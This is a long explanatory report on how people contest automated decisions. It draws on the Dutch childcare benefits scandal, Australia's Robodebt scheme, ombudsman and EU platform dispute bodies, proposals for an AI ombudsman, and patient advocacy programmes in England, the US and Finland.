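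Software played a smaller part than many accounts suggest. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score benefit applications for risk, and one of the inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. Officials then checked the applications with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they saw the score but not the reasons for it. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

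The model selected people for checks, but the Eindhoven families came under suspicion because their agency was investigated, not because of a score. A technical expert could have exposed the model's discrimination years earlier, yet correcting the model alone would not have saved these families. They needed someone to challenge the all-or-nothing rule, which turned small errors into ruinous debts.

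### What the Dutch compensation has achieved

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. By the end of 2025 it had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications, according to a letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. It had recognised 43,753 parents, who received an average of about €40,400. About 60% got the minimum. All these figures except the number of applications come from the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), in which the government answers MPs' questions.

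The same answers give a rare count of how many parents each stage of review added. The full assessment recognised 14,805 parents whom a quick first test had turned down. It gave great weight to the parent's own account, so it had information that the first test lacked. Only 92 parents had been recognised after objecting to the full assessment, although almost 14,000 had objected to a refusal. Thousands of objections were still open, and the full assessment had probably already found most of the strong cases. Even so, the full assessment helped far more parents than the objections did.

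The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, of which just over €1.7 billion was this basic compensation. The government had made €11.6 billion available in total, or about €265,000 for every recognised parent. Parents do not receive all of that, because the budget also covers cancelled debts, further damages, help for families and the running of the scheme.

Binding orders have not made the scheme fast. Dutch courts had set the recovery agency 17,937 deadlines for decisions, and it had missed 14,083 of them, almost four in five. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that penalty payments no longer worked as an incentive, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). The ministry accepted that it had built a system that could not cope with so many people, and courts cannot supply the agency with more staff.

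Parents whose losses exceeded the basic payment can claim more, and over 20,000 had done so by June 2026. One committee assessed these claims individually. The ministry estimated that finishing them this way would take another ten to twenty years, so it moved most parents to routes that pay fixed sums. According to the government's answers on 1848.nl, a loss on these routes is presumed to result from the scandal if the parent plausibly shows that the event that led to it happened after the benefit problems began. A parent who wants the actual loss calculated has to show both the cause and the amount.

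Even the simpler routes are slow. SGH, a foundation that handles many of the claims, was completing about 300 a month in September and needed to reach at least 675, according to Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). It had about 7,250 claims waiting in July. At 300 a month, those would take about two years, but the government wants to finish by the end of 2027. *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026) describes an October 2026 bill that would set out the steps, time limits and support more clearly.

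Generous rules may also have led the ministry to pay the wrong people. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and that senior officials had ignored internal warnings (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). At €30,000 or more each, their compensation would total at least €600 million. NRC's sources also said that the extra cases had delayed help for real victims.

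The ministry called the report incorrect and incomplete. Its records show whether officials sent a parent the standard letter, but not whether or how the parent replied, so they cannot prove who was a victim. Finding out would require assessing every parent again, which Palmen has refused to do because it would cause more delay and distress. The true number will probably remain unknown. Requiring strict proof would have reduced wrong payments, but parents would have had to provide paperwork again, often about events a decade old.

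Some of the people harmed were children who had never claimed the benefit themselves. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the Dutch state liable for harm to one parent's children, who had brought the case themselves (Blik op nieuws, *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*). Eight days later, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, three MPs from different parties, put questions to the government about the ruling (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026). The ruling concerns one family, so other children may have to bring their own cases unless the government extends the result to them.

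## What the ombudsman model offers

Ombudsmen who oversee government usually cannot give orders, so the Dutch government could accept much of the National Ombudsman's criticism in 2017 and still pay the families nothing. But these ombudsmen can read files that an affected person or an advocate would never see. Some ombudsmen for private companies can also make a firm pay.

### How an ombudsman handles a complaint

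Someone who has complained to an agency without success can take the complaint to its ombudsman for free. The ombudsman's staff check that the office covers the agency and that a tribunal would not be a better place for the dispute, then ask the agency for its file and its account of what happened. Many complaints end at this stage because the agency notices its mistake and corrects it. Otherwise the ombudsman can investigate, decide whether the agency acted unlawfully, unfairly or carelessly, and recommend a remedy.

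An ombudsman's staff collect the evidence, whereas in most courts each party has to find and present its own. The complainant therefore doesn't need a lawyer or a theory of what went wrong, which suits automated decisions well. DiJuana Davis, for example, could have complained that TennCare had ended her family's cover for no reason, and left an investigator to discover that its eligibility system, TEDS, had merged two households.

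The Venice Commission advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law. Its *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019) set out what European governments should provide, including free access for complainants, a legally enforceable right for the ombudsman to see all relevant documents and databases, and the power to investigate without a complaint. An agency that withholds its formula from an affected person as a trade secret should therefore not be able to withhold it from an ombudsman on the same grounds.

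An ombudsman's power to investigate on its own initiative matters because most people never complain. According to the Council of Europe, Portuguese law grants this power particularly to protect people who are vulnerable because of their age, race, ethnicity, gender or disability. An ombudsman who receives five similar complaints can ask the agency how many other people the same rule affected, and ask it to repay them all.

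An ombudsman puts pressure on an agency that refuses mainly by publishing a report, which journalists, members of parliament and lawyers can then use. This works best when the agency fears embarrassment. It is also slow, so anyone with an appeal deadline should file the appeal as well.

### Ombudsmen who can bind a company

The UK Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between consumers and firms such as banks, lenders and insurers. The firm normally has eight weeks to answer a complaint, after which the consumer can go to the service. An investigator proposes an outcome, and either party can reject it and ask an ombudsman for a final decision. If the consumer accepts that decision, it binds the firm, up to a compensation limit of several hundred thousand pounds. A consumer who rejects it can still go to court.

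The service's binding power helps most with errors that people can already spot for themselves. Suppose Lena, whose lender recorded two missed payments instead of one, lives in Britain. The service could tell the lender to correct her file, reconsider her application and pay her for the trouble. It would be much less likely to tell the lender that a pass mark of 640 is too high, because it generally leaves lenders to decide how much risk to take.

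Firms pay for the service through a levy and a fee for each case beyond a small free allowance, even if they win. Unlike most public-sector ombudsmen, the service therefore does not depend on a government budget. The case fee also gives a firm some reason to settle a small complaint early. The service decides individual complaints and has no general power to open an investigation into a lender's scoring model. It can report a pattern of complaints to the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, which can investigate.

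### The EU's dispute bodies for online platforms

The Digital Services Act gives people in the EU a similar route when an online platform removes a post, suspends an account or refuses to remove something they reported. Under Article 21, they can take the dispute to any out-of-court body that a national regulator has certified for that kind of case. The body should normally decide within 90 days, or 180 if the case is complex. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision.

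Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, is one of the largest dispute bodies. It reported receiving nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, of which about 3,300 fell within its remit, and issuing more than 1,500 decisions. Over three-quarters of the decisions went against the platform. That figure includes default decisions, in which the centre ruled for the user because the platform had not supplied the disputed content, so it partly measures how well platforms cooperated. The European Commission reported that in the first half of 2025 the dispute bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

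Neither figure is an error rate for content moderation, for the same reason that New York's overturn rate is not an error rate for insurance denials. A few thousand disputes are also a tiny sample of the billions of moderation decisions that platforms make in Europe.

The bodies charge users little or nothing and get most of their income from platforms. Appeals Centre Europe started with a €15 million grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board, and set a fee of €95 per case for platforms. Because the grant came from Meta's money, people may worry about bias towards Meta. The case fees could create a bias towards users, because users choose which body to use and will bring more cases, and so more fees, to one that often rules for them. Certification is supposed to guard against both kinds of bias.

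Platforms can ignore the rulings, so users need to know how often they comply. The act requires platforms to publish the share of decisions they implement. That share is a better guide than the overturn rate to what a complaint will achieve.

| | Public-sector ombudsman | UK Financial Ombudsman Service | EU platform dispute body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Usually the government or parliament | Firms | Mainly platforms |
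| Can it demand records? | Usually | Yes | No, but it may rule against a platform that sends nothing |
| Does its decision bind? | Usually not | Yes, if the consumer accepts it | No |
| Can it investigate without a complaint? | Usually | No | No |

### How Robodebt created false debts

A public-sector ombudsman had a good opportunity to stop Australia's Robodebt scheme, an unlawful automated system. Complaints arrived early, the ombudsman opened an investigation within months, and the agency gave investigators access, but the scheme ran for another two and a half years.

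The Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits through its Centrelink programme, had long compared the income people declared with the income employers reported to the tax office. According to the Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), this matching produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff could investigate only the 20,000 or so that seemed riskiest. In July 2016 the department launched an online system to deal with the rest. It expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, some 39 times as many as before.

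Most of the savings came from giving the work to the people under review. Staff could previously use the department's legal powers to get pay records from employers. Now those people had to find old payslips, some from as far back as 2010, and enter the figures online. If they did not respond or left gaps, the software divided the employer's total evenly over the period of employment and used the average for each missing fortnight.

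But entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. In a simplified example, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. A person earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses the job, and claims the benefit for the next 13. The employer reports A$26,000 for the whole year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.

| Period | Actual income per fortnight | Income after averaging | Benefit the person received | Benefit due after averaging |
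|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | 2,000 | 1,000 | None | None |
| 13 fortnights out of work | 0 | 1,000 | 600 | 175 |

On the averaged figures, the benefit should have been lower by 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, the person supposedly owes 13 × 425 = A$5,525, although the true debt is zero. The department could also add a 10% recovery fee, which would bring the demand to A$6,077.50.

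Averaging could also make a debt too small. Suppose someone claimed the same benefit all year, earned A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and declared none of it. Their benefit should have been reduced by A$425 in each fortnight they worked, so the true overpayment would be 13 × 425 = A$5,525. Averaging gives earnings of A$500 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit by A$175 in all 26 fortnights and produce a debt of 26 × 175 = A$4,550. The department could not know whether a debt was too large or too small without the fortnightly figures it had stopped collecting.

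### What the Ombudsman examined

The Commonwealth Ombudsman received 331 complaints about these debts in the five months to March 2017, according to an answer published by the Parliament of Australia. The department sent debt notices to 126,571 people under the system in 2016. The periods only partly overlap, but the figures suggest that well under 1% of those people complained to the Ombudsman. In January 2017 the Ombudsman's office opened an investigation on its own initiative.

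Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, published the results that April. His staff had visited the department, attended briefings and read key documents. They found that early letters left out the phone number of the team that handled the debts, that many people did not know the software would average their income, and that call-centre staff often could not explain the system. The department had also applied the recovery fee automatically to people who never replied, some of whom may not have received the first letter.

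Glenn made eight recommendations, including clearer letters, more help with old pay records, and a review of some recovery fees, and the department accepted them all. It had already made some changes during the investigation, such as no longer automatically charging the fee to people who responded. These changes probably saved some people money and distress.

Yet the report reassured the department on the most important question. Glenn's staff had examined the rules built into the software and were "satisfied the debts raised by the OCI are accurate", based on the information the department held. (OCI, short for online compliance intervention, was the system's official name.) In the example above, A$5,525 is "accurate" in this sense because the software correctly applied the averaging rule to an annual total. An investigator applying the same rule by hand would get the same answer. That check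 can reveal a coding error but not a rule that misstates the law.

The report also objected to critics' claims of a 20% error rate. In about 20% of cases, the department raised no debt after contact with the person, much as under the old manual process. The Ombudsman was right that asking someone a question is not the same as making an error. But the figure covered only people who had been in contact with the department. It did not measure how many debts were false among people who never replied, whose income the software was most likely to average.

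Two years later, in April 2019, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) followed up and welcomed "significant progress" on the recommendations. Seven months later, the government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for a debt. The investigation would have received a perfect score if judged by the share of recommendations the agency accepted.

### What the Royal Commission found

A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023 and concluded that the 2017 investigation "did more harm than good". It found that the investigation's report, by avoiding the question of legality, gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy which enabled it to continue", as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. Ministers and officials could answer advocacy groups, journalists and political opponents by pointing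 to an independent report.

The Ombudsman's staff had noticed the legal problem and drafted a passage about it, but Glenn left it out. According to the commission, he took none of the steps open to him to get the question resolved, and could have published the draft text even without an answer.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that Serena Wilson, then a deputy secretary in the department responsible for welfare policy, engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman during the investigation. It made a separate finding against Mark Withnell, another senior official, over the preparation of the original cabinet proposal. Neither case went to prosecutors, because important admissions made to the commission could not be used in a criminal court and there was not enough other evidence.

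These findings suggest different remedies. If the main problem was deception, ombudsmen need stronger powers, and officials who mislead them need to face penalties. If it was caution, ombudsmen need the confidence to publish doubts they have not yet resolved. Both played a part, but the omitted passage makes caution harder to excuse, because the Ombudsman could have published it without any extra powers. The royal commission made 57 recommendations, including a legal duty on agencies to help the Ombudsman's investigations. *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, lists stronger oversight bodies as one of the themes.

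Better technical staff would probably not have changed the outcome. Glenn's report explained averaging clearly and said that it could overstate debts for people with irregular incomes. But the report did not say plainly that the law might not allow the department to treat an average as proof of a debt.

### Why tribunal wins did not stop the scheme

Some people won on this point when they challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace a government decision with its own. In several decisions in 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, held that the department had to prove a debt and could not do so with an average. A person who had lost their old payslips did not owe money merely because they could not disprove the calculation.

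The department accepted such losses and kept using the same method for everyone else. Decisions at the tribunal's first level bound the department only in the case at hand, and the tribunal did not normally publish them, so other people with Robodebt notices had no easy way to learn of them. By not appealing to the second level, the department avoided the risk of a public ruling that others could cite and that might have settled the matter.

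The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) grouped the tribunal with the government's lawyers, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner as checks that might have prevented the scheme from continuing, but "did not or could not". The tribunal and the Ombudsman could have made up for each other's weaknesses, because the tribunal had reached the right legal answer but could not apply it to everyone, and the Ombudsman, who could look at the whole scheme, published no legal answer. An ombudsman can find systemic faults with little effort by reading a sample of the unpublished tribunal cases an agency lost and asking the agency why it did not appeal.

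Court action ended the government's practice of raising debts from averaged income alone. After the government cancelled Madeleine Masterton's debt, Victoria Legal Aid continued with Deanna Amato's case. The government announced the end of the practice in November 2019, and on 27 November the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that averaged tax data could not establish that Amato owed a debt. The Ombudsman then opened a new investigation into averaging, as the law blog barnoldlaw (2021) recounts, quoting the resulting report.

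The robodebt scheme took more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay A$475 million in compensation on top of the refunds and the first class action settlement, after the group's lawyers argued that new evidence from the royal commission justified more.

The Dutch National Ombudsman and the Commonwealth Ombudsman published their reports within four months of each other, and the reports failed for different reasons. The Dutch government did not follow a recommendation that would have helped the families, so binding powers would have helped them. The Australian department agreed to every recommendation, but none dealt with the fault that made the debts unlawful, so binding powers would not have helped the Australians.

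### What ombudsmen now ask about AI

The European Ombudsman handles complaints about EU institutions. In March 2024 the office began asking the European Commission how it used AI in its own decisions, without waiting for a complaint. The office's *Closing Note on the Strategic Initiative* covers three systems that the Commission was still developing or buying. One would summarise comments from the public on proposed laws, and another would help staff search large files in competition cases. The third, called CHAI, would find sources and draft replies for officials answering complaints that a national government had broken EU law.

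The Commission said that its staff would stay in control, but the Ombudsman doubted that this was enough. An official who repeats all the software's work gains nothing from using it, so in practice the official will check only part of it. The Ombudsman suggested training staff in the errors such systems make and encouraging them in writing to depart from the software's suggestions. The Ombudsman also proposed that the Commission consider telling people when AI had helped to write a reply.

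The office also argued that the Commission must use accurate evidence, give reasons for its decisions and take responsibility for them, whether or not the AI Act classifies a system as high-risk. Many of the act's requirements will not apply to EU institutions' systems until 2030. A complainant can rely on ordinary duties of good administration before then, and an ombudsman can apply those duties without first deciding whether the software counts as AI.

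The Ombudsman made these suggestions before the systems were in use, when they are easiest to change. An individual appeal can only come after a decision has harmed someone. But acting early meant the Ombudsman had to assess plans and promises instead of results. On 3 December 2026, the office opened an inquiry into how the Commission handles these same complaints about breaches of EU law (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens own-initiative inquiry into Commission’s handling of infringement complaints*, 2026).

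A Polish company's complaint led to a more specific inquiry. The company had applied for money from an EU programme for innovative businesses and suspected that the outside experts who judged its proposal had used AI tools, making the evaluation unfair. It complained in October 2025, and the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry the following February, according to the Ombudsman's case record. The office said at the time that investigators had asked what rules applied to the experts and whether the experts had to disclose any use of AI, and that they planned to inspect the agency's documents.

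On 30 October 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the current Ombudsman, asked the Commission to strengthen accountability and transparency when experts use AI. Her main request, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation* (2026), was for better records. This is sensible, because a later applicant who suspects that an expert used AI cannot prove it if nobody recorded it. But the request took a year, and better records of future evaluations will not help the Polish company find out how experts judged its own proposal.

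Some of the office's other AI work has less to do with individual cases. In October it closed an inquiry into data on AI models' energy use, and in November it asked the Commission to increase the transparency of the bodies that write technical standards for AI (the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). The standards could affect many future decisions, but the request will not overturn a refusal for any applicant.

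Most ombudsmen deal with more ordinary problems. On 9 October 2026, 28 Belgian ombudsman services jointly warned that automated systems were shutting people out, according to The Brussels Times' *'Trapped in AI loop'* (2026). Callers to telecom companies get stuck with an AI system and never reach a human. Web forms offer fixed choices, none of which fits the problem, and people who find a phone number may hear a message sending them back to the form. David Baele, the federal ombudsman, said that even highly educated people comfortable with technology were struggling.

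The 28 services received more than 117,000 questions and complaints in 2025, nearly 10,000 more than the year before. About 71,000 concerned consumer matters such as telecoms, banking and energy, and 36,000 concerned public services. The totals cover all kinds of complaints, so the increase does not show how much harm automation did. They also exclude people who gave up inside the loop, a group the services say is growing. Since the start of 2026, Belgian federal departments have had to offer contact by phone, by post and at a counter. A person who cannot get past a chatbot at one of these departments can complain about that without showing that any decision was wrong.

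Ombudsmen also have to decide how to use software themselves, particularly as AI-written complaints add to their workload. The European Network of Ombudsmen, which connects national and regional offices with the European Ombudsman, published a code of good practice in October 2026 (the European Ombudsman's *The Code of Good Practice for Ombudsmen Institutions* (2026)). The code covers the offices' use of technology, including AI, and is part of a report for the network's 30th anniversary, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe’s ombudsmen mark 30 years with focus on tech, climate, rights* (2026).

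Such a code is needed because an office that used software to reject complaints outside its remit would itself be making automated decisions about people who had come to complain about one. Software that sorted complaints by topic could also spread complaints about a new kind of fault across several categories, so that nobody saw the pattern. A cautious office might let software suggest a category but have a person read every complaint before rejecting it.

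### Whether AI needs its own ombudsman

Since 2018, people in several countries have proposed a new office for complaints about AI or digital technology.

In 2018, Doteveryone, a British think tank that has since closed, made one of the more detailed proposals. It called for an Office for Responsible Technology that would set standards for how technology companies handle complaints and check whether companies met them. If a company failed to resolve a dispute, the office or an ombudsman for the sector would mediate. Doteveryone's *The Office for Responsible Technology* suggests first adapting existing schemes, for example by giving the financial ombudsman new powers over discriminatory mortgage algorithms, and creating new schemes only where there are gaps. It also proposes that any remedy one person wins be open to others with the same problem. Doteveryone acknowledged that many of these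 ideas were unproven in the UK.

A 2022 white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, proposed an ombudsman who would settle disputes about AI and keep a public record of incidents. Route Fifty's *Make AI accountable by adding redress tools, researchers say* reports that the researchers also wanted consumer groups and universities to be able to bring cases, because these groups had discovered most of the known harmful or biased systems. In Canada, Badri Narayanan has proposed an AI Ombudsperson Office, a national platform for reporting incidents, and liability laws that would make it easier for people to bring claims.

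The idea has supporters in very different political systems. Boris Chernyshov, a deputy speaker of Russia's lower house, has asked the digital ministry to create a federal ombudsman for AI, according to the Russian news site www1.ru. The ombudsman would hear complaints from people and companies about decisions made with AI, analyse errors in algorithms, help settle disputes before they reached court, and advise the government. The office would be of little use if it could not criticise the government's own systems, and calling it an ombudsman does not guarantee that it could.

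A single office has advantages. Specialists who can examine a model are scarce and expensive, and an ombudsman for one region or industry may not have enough work for them. The same supplier may sell similar software to a hospital, a city and an employer, whose complaints would go to three different ombudsmen or to none. A shared record of incidents could reveal a fault that each had taken for an isolated error. A new office could also cover areas such as hiring, where rejected applicants in many countries have no ombudsman.

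But the office would have to know which complaints it could handle. People who receive a refusal letter often cannot tell whether software played any part, and they could seldom have found out from what Australian agencies published. If the ombudsman could act only on AI decisions, the agency could begin every case by arguing that its system was a simple calculation, or that a human had made the final decision. A narrow definition of AI would have excluded Robodebt, one of the best-known automated welfare scandals, because its averaging was a division that anyone could do on a calculator.

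A specialist in models may also miss faults in the rules a system applies. In the Dutch scandal the most damaging fault was the all-or-nothing reading of the law, and in Arkansas the state chose how many hours of care each tier received. Someone who knows benefits law is more likely to question such rules than someone hired to test software. If the technical office and the welfare ombudsman were separate, each might assume that the other had examined the rule.

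Most countries would probably do better to leave complaints with their existing ombudsmen and give them shared technical staff. An investigator who knows the law would remain in charge of each case and could ask a specialist to test the software if there were questions about it. New ombudsmen would be needed only for people who currently have none. Doteveryone proposed something close to this, and it avoids sending complainants to different offices depending on a fact that only the decision-maker knows.

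The case for a separate office would be stronger if most serious faults were in models rather than in data, rules or staff practice. Nobody has counted these faults in a representative sample of complaints. Ombudsmen could start by recording, for every complaint they close, whether software contributed to the decision and which part of it was wrong. Until they do, a country that creates an AI ombudsman will have to guess how much work the office will have.

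## What patient advocates offer

An ombudsman has to hear both sides and usually waits until the organisation has had a chance to put things right. Some people need help sooner, from someone on their side. Health care has several long-running schemes that provide this help, because patients are badly placed to complain alone. They may be in pain or heavily medicated, and they may need more treatment from the people they want to complain about. The evidence is in medical records and insurance contracts that few patients can understand, and the hospital or insurer holds most of it.

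Most unhappy patients in England never complain. Healthwatch England, the official body that gathers patients' views, polled 2,650 adults who had a poor experience with the National Health Service (NHS). Healthwatch Trafford's *NHS complaints system lets people down, warns patient champion* (2025) reports that 56% took no action and 9% made a formal complaint. Healthwatch England's *A pain to complain* (2025) reports that, of those who did not complain, 20% were scared it would affect their treatment and 19% did not know who to contact.

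### Five kinds of patient advocate

*Patient and public involvement in health and social care*, part of a 2007 law, requires English councils to arrange free, independent help for people complaining about the NHS. The advocate helps word the complaint, sends it to the right organisation, goes to meetings and can keep helping until the ombudsman has dealt with it. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's guide *Independent advocacy* is meant to promote advocacy, so its stories naturally end well. In one, a hospital stopped treating Ravi (not his real name), who has schizophrenia and cannot read or write, after a consultant accused him of verbal aggression. An advocate helped him write a complaint, went to the meeting with him and asked the hospital to record it so he could listen to it later. He got an emergency appointment within a fortnight.

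England has separate advocates for people detained in psychiatric hospitals and some other mental health patients. According to NICE, which writes guidance for the NHS, under-18s are also entitled to one if doctors are considering certain treatments for them, such as electroconvulsive therapy. These advocates have stronger legal powers and can meet the patient in private, question staff and, with the patient's consent, read the records.

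Every US state has a long-term care ombudsman for people in nursing homes and similar places. Staff and volunteers visit without waiting for a complaint. Federal law requires them to represent the residents' interests, so they are advocates despite the title "ombudsman".

Many US states also have a consumer assistance programme, which helps people in disputes with health insurers. The title "ombudsman" is common here too. NCSL's *Consumer Assistance Programs* (2010), from an organisation that serves state legislatures, mentions state "ombudsman" offices that can provide legal advice. Giving one side legal advice is an advocate's job, whatever the office is called. Maryland's programme has "advocacy" in its name and writes patients' appeals for them, but the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Health Education and Advocacy Unit* describes its work as "free mediation services".

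Finnish patient ombudsmen explain patients' rights and help patients write complaints, but do not decide anything. Hospitals and clinics used to appoint their own ombudsmen, but since 2024 the regional authorities that run most public health care have arranged the service.

| Advocate | Who pays | Who appoints | What the advocate may see | Whose side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS complaints advocate, England | Central government, through councils | An organisation the council hires | Whatever the patient shares or authorises | The patient's |
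| Mental health advocate, England | Councils | An organisation the council hires | Records, with the patient's consent | The patient's |
| Long-term care ombudsman, US | Federal and state governments | The state ombudsman's office | The home, its residents and, with consent, their records | The residents' |
| Consumer assistance programme, Maryland | The state | The Attorney General's office | The insurer's terms and criteria, and medical records with consent | The patient's |
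| Patient ombudsman, Finland | Regional authorities | Regional authorities | Whatever the patient authorises | Helps the patient, but may share an employer with the doctor |

### When the advocate works for the hospital

Most English hospitals also have a Patient Advice and Liaison Service (PALS), whose staff try to settle problems before they become formal complaints. They know whom to phone and may be able to sort out a lost referral the same day. But they work for the hospital and can't force a senior doctor to answer. Healthwatch England quoted one patient who had waited three months while PALS struggled to get a response from the emergency department.

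The government foresaw some of this when it created PALS. The notes to the *Health and Social Care Act 2001* said PALS would tell patients about independent advocates but would "not control access" to them. Councils must also consider whether the advocates they fund are independent of the people being complained about.

The main argument for insiders is that hospitals can easily ignore outsiders. The Dash review, a 2025 government review of patient safety bodies, found more than 20 organisations collecting patients' feedback. It said the distance between bodies such as Healthwatch England and NHS services "risks a lack of action and change", as quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *The Dash review and its impact on the future of patient advocacy*. The government's Health Bill would abolish Healthwatch England and its local branches. A new directorate inside central government would collect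 patients' views and improve the complaints process, according to the UK government's *Health Bill patient voice fact sheet*.

English councils object that disbanding Healthwatch could make NHS organisations seem to "mark their own homework" (Local Government Association, *Disbanding Healthwatch risks health and care services 'marking their own homework'*). In its evidence to MPs, *Health Bill* (2026), Healthwatch England takes no position but asks them to consider whether patients would keep an independent way to raise concerns. The bill had not changed anything for patients by August 2026, according to Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *Health Bill update* (2026).

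Healthwatch mostly gathers opinions and does not represent individuals, but the same argument applies to advocates. Insiders are probably better at fixing mistakes that the organisation has no reason to defend, but they are badly placed when the person's success would cost their employer money or embarrass its managers. An advocate employed by a benefits agency could correct a wrong address, but would find it much harder to argue that the agency's formula was unlawful and that the agency owed thousands of people money.

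Advocates outside the organisation can have conflicts too. English councils arrange both NHS complaints advocacy and social care, and Healthwatch England (2015) objected that people complaining about social care had less access to advocates. Maryland's unit belongs to the Attorney General, who also represents the state's agencies. That matters little when the complaint is against an insurer, but 8% of the complaints the unit closed in the year to June 2025 involved the state's own insurance marketplace. A similar unit for automated benefit decisions would face this conflict in almost every case.

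### One insurance denial in Maryland

A Maryland man who needed back surgery was taking several opioid tablets a day, which left him confused and dizzy, and he could no longer work full time. His insurer decided that the operation was not medically necessary. The Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Health Insurance Carrier Appeals and Grievances Process* describes how his case ended and how the office handles similar cases.

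1. The insurer sends a denial letter, which must say that the unit can help.
2. The patient signs a form that lets the unit see the medical records.
3. The unit asks the insurer for the contract terms and medical criteria behind the denial, and exactly which of them the patient failed to meet. The insurer has seven working days to answer.
4. The unit gets information from the patient and the doctor, compares it with the criteria, and asks the insurer to reconsider. Many cases end here.
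5. If the insurer still refuses, the unit writes a formal appeal. The insurer has 30 working days to decide if the patient has not yet had the treatment. The man's insurer rejected a second-level appeal.
6. The unit sends the case to the state's insurance regulator, which has an independent doctor in the right specialty review it at the insurer's expense. The regulator normally has 45 days to decide, or 24 hours in an emergency. The man won at this stage, had his operation and later reported a much better quality of life.

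In the third step, the unit finds out in about a week which criteria the patient failed to meet, and its staff know how to use that information. Most people who contest an automated decision have nothing like this.

Those staff don't always need medical knowledge. One insurer refused to pay for a genetic test that monitored a patient's blood cancer because the patient had not got permission from an outside company. The unit pointed out that the patient's insurance documents did not require that permission, and the insurer paid, saving the patient $4,000.

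Another insurer kept processing a young child's therapy as "rehabilitative" (restoring a lost skill) when it was "habilitative" (helping the child learn a skill for the first time). The parents had complained repeatedly, but the insurer paid the claims only after two appeals made with the unit's help. Software could easily produce a repeated error like this, although the unit's account does not give the cause.

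### What the programmes achieve

In the year to June 2025 the Maryland unit closed 2,068 complaints of all kinds and saved or recovered nearly $2.6 million for patients. Of these, 712 were about insurers' denials or eligibility decisions, and the unit took up 449. In some of the cases it did not take up, the person never returned the consent form. Half of the 449 cases ended with a decision changed at least partly in the patient's favour.

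The unit may not have caused all of these changes. Across the state, insurers changed 56% of the medical necessity denials that patients appealed internally, compared with 52% in the unit's cases. The unit had only about 130 such cases, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Its clients may also have had harder cases, if they asked for help only after failing alone. Most of the unit's other cases were about treatments that the insurer said the contract did not cover, and the statewide figure excludes these.

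The money recovered is an even worse measure. The unit saved patients over $3.3 million in the 2023 financial year, according to the Maryland Psychiatric Society's *HEAU Saves Patients Over $3M*, and over $5.4 million in 2024, according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Health Education and Advocacy Unit Saves Over $5.4 Million for Patients* (2024). It closed about 2,000 complaints each year. A few very expensive treatments could explain why the total fell by half between 2024 and 2025, even if the unit's work was just as valuable.

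Other programmes report higher success rates, but they count different things. Connecticut's health care advocate told ProPublica that the office resolves or overturns about 80% of denials in the patient's favour. Appeals can take a lot of work. Staff at the Community Service Society, a New York charity that helps with appeals, sometimes read thousands of pages of medical records and write appeals of 15 to 20 pages.

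The broadest figures are old, from the first year of the programmes that the Affordable Care Act of 2010 funded across the US. *Summary of Consumer Assistance Program Grant Data*, from CMS, the federal agency that made the grants, reports that 35 of the programmes helped 207,460 people and saved them more than $18 million. Of the cases recorded as resolved, 76% ended well for the person, but this includes people who only needed help finding insurance. Insurers' decisions changed in 48% of the closed appeals over denied coverage or benefits. That percentage is based on only about 4,200 of the 25,588 appeals the programmes reported, and many of the rest were still open or had incomplete data.

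The grants came to nearly $30 million, more than the programmes saved people that year. The comparison is unfair to the programmes, because many were still hiring staff and the savings figure leaves out the value of getting treatment or insurance. But none of these figures comes from comparing similar patients with and without an advocate, whereas the trials of legal help made that kind of comparison for tenants and unemployed people.

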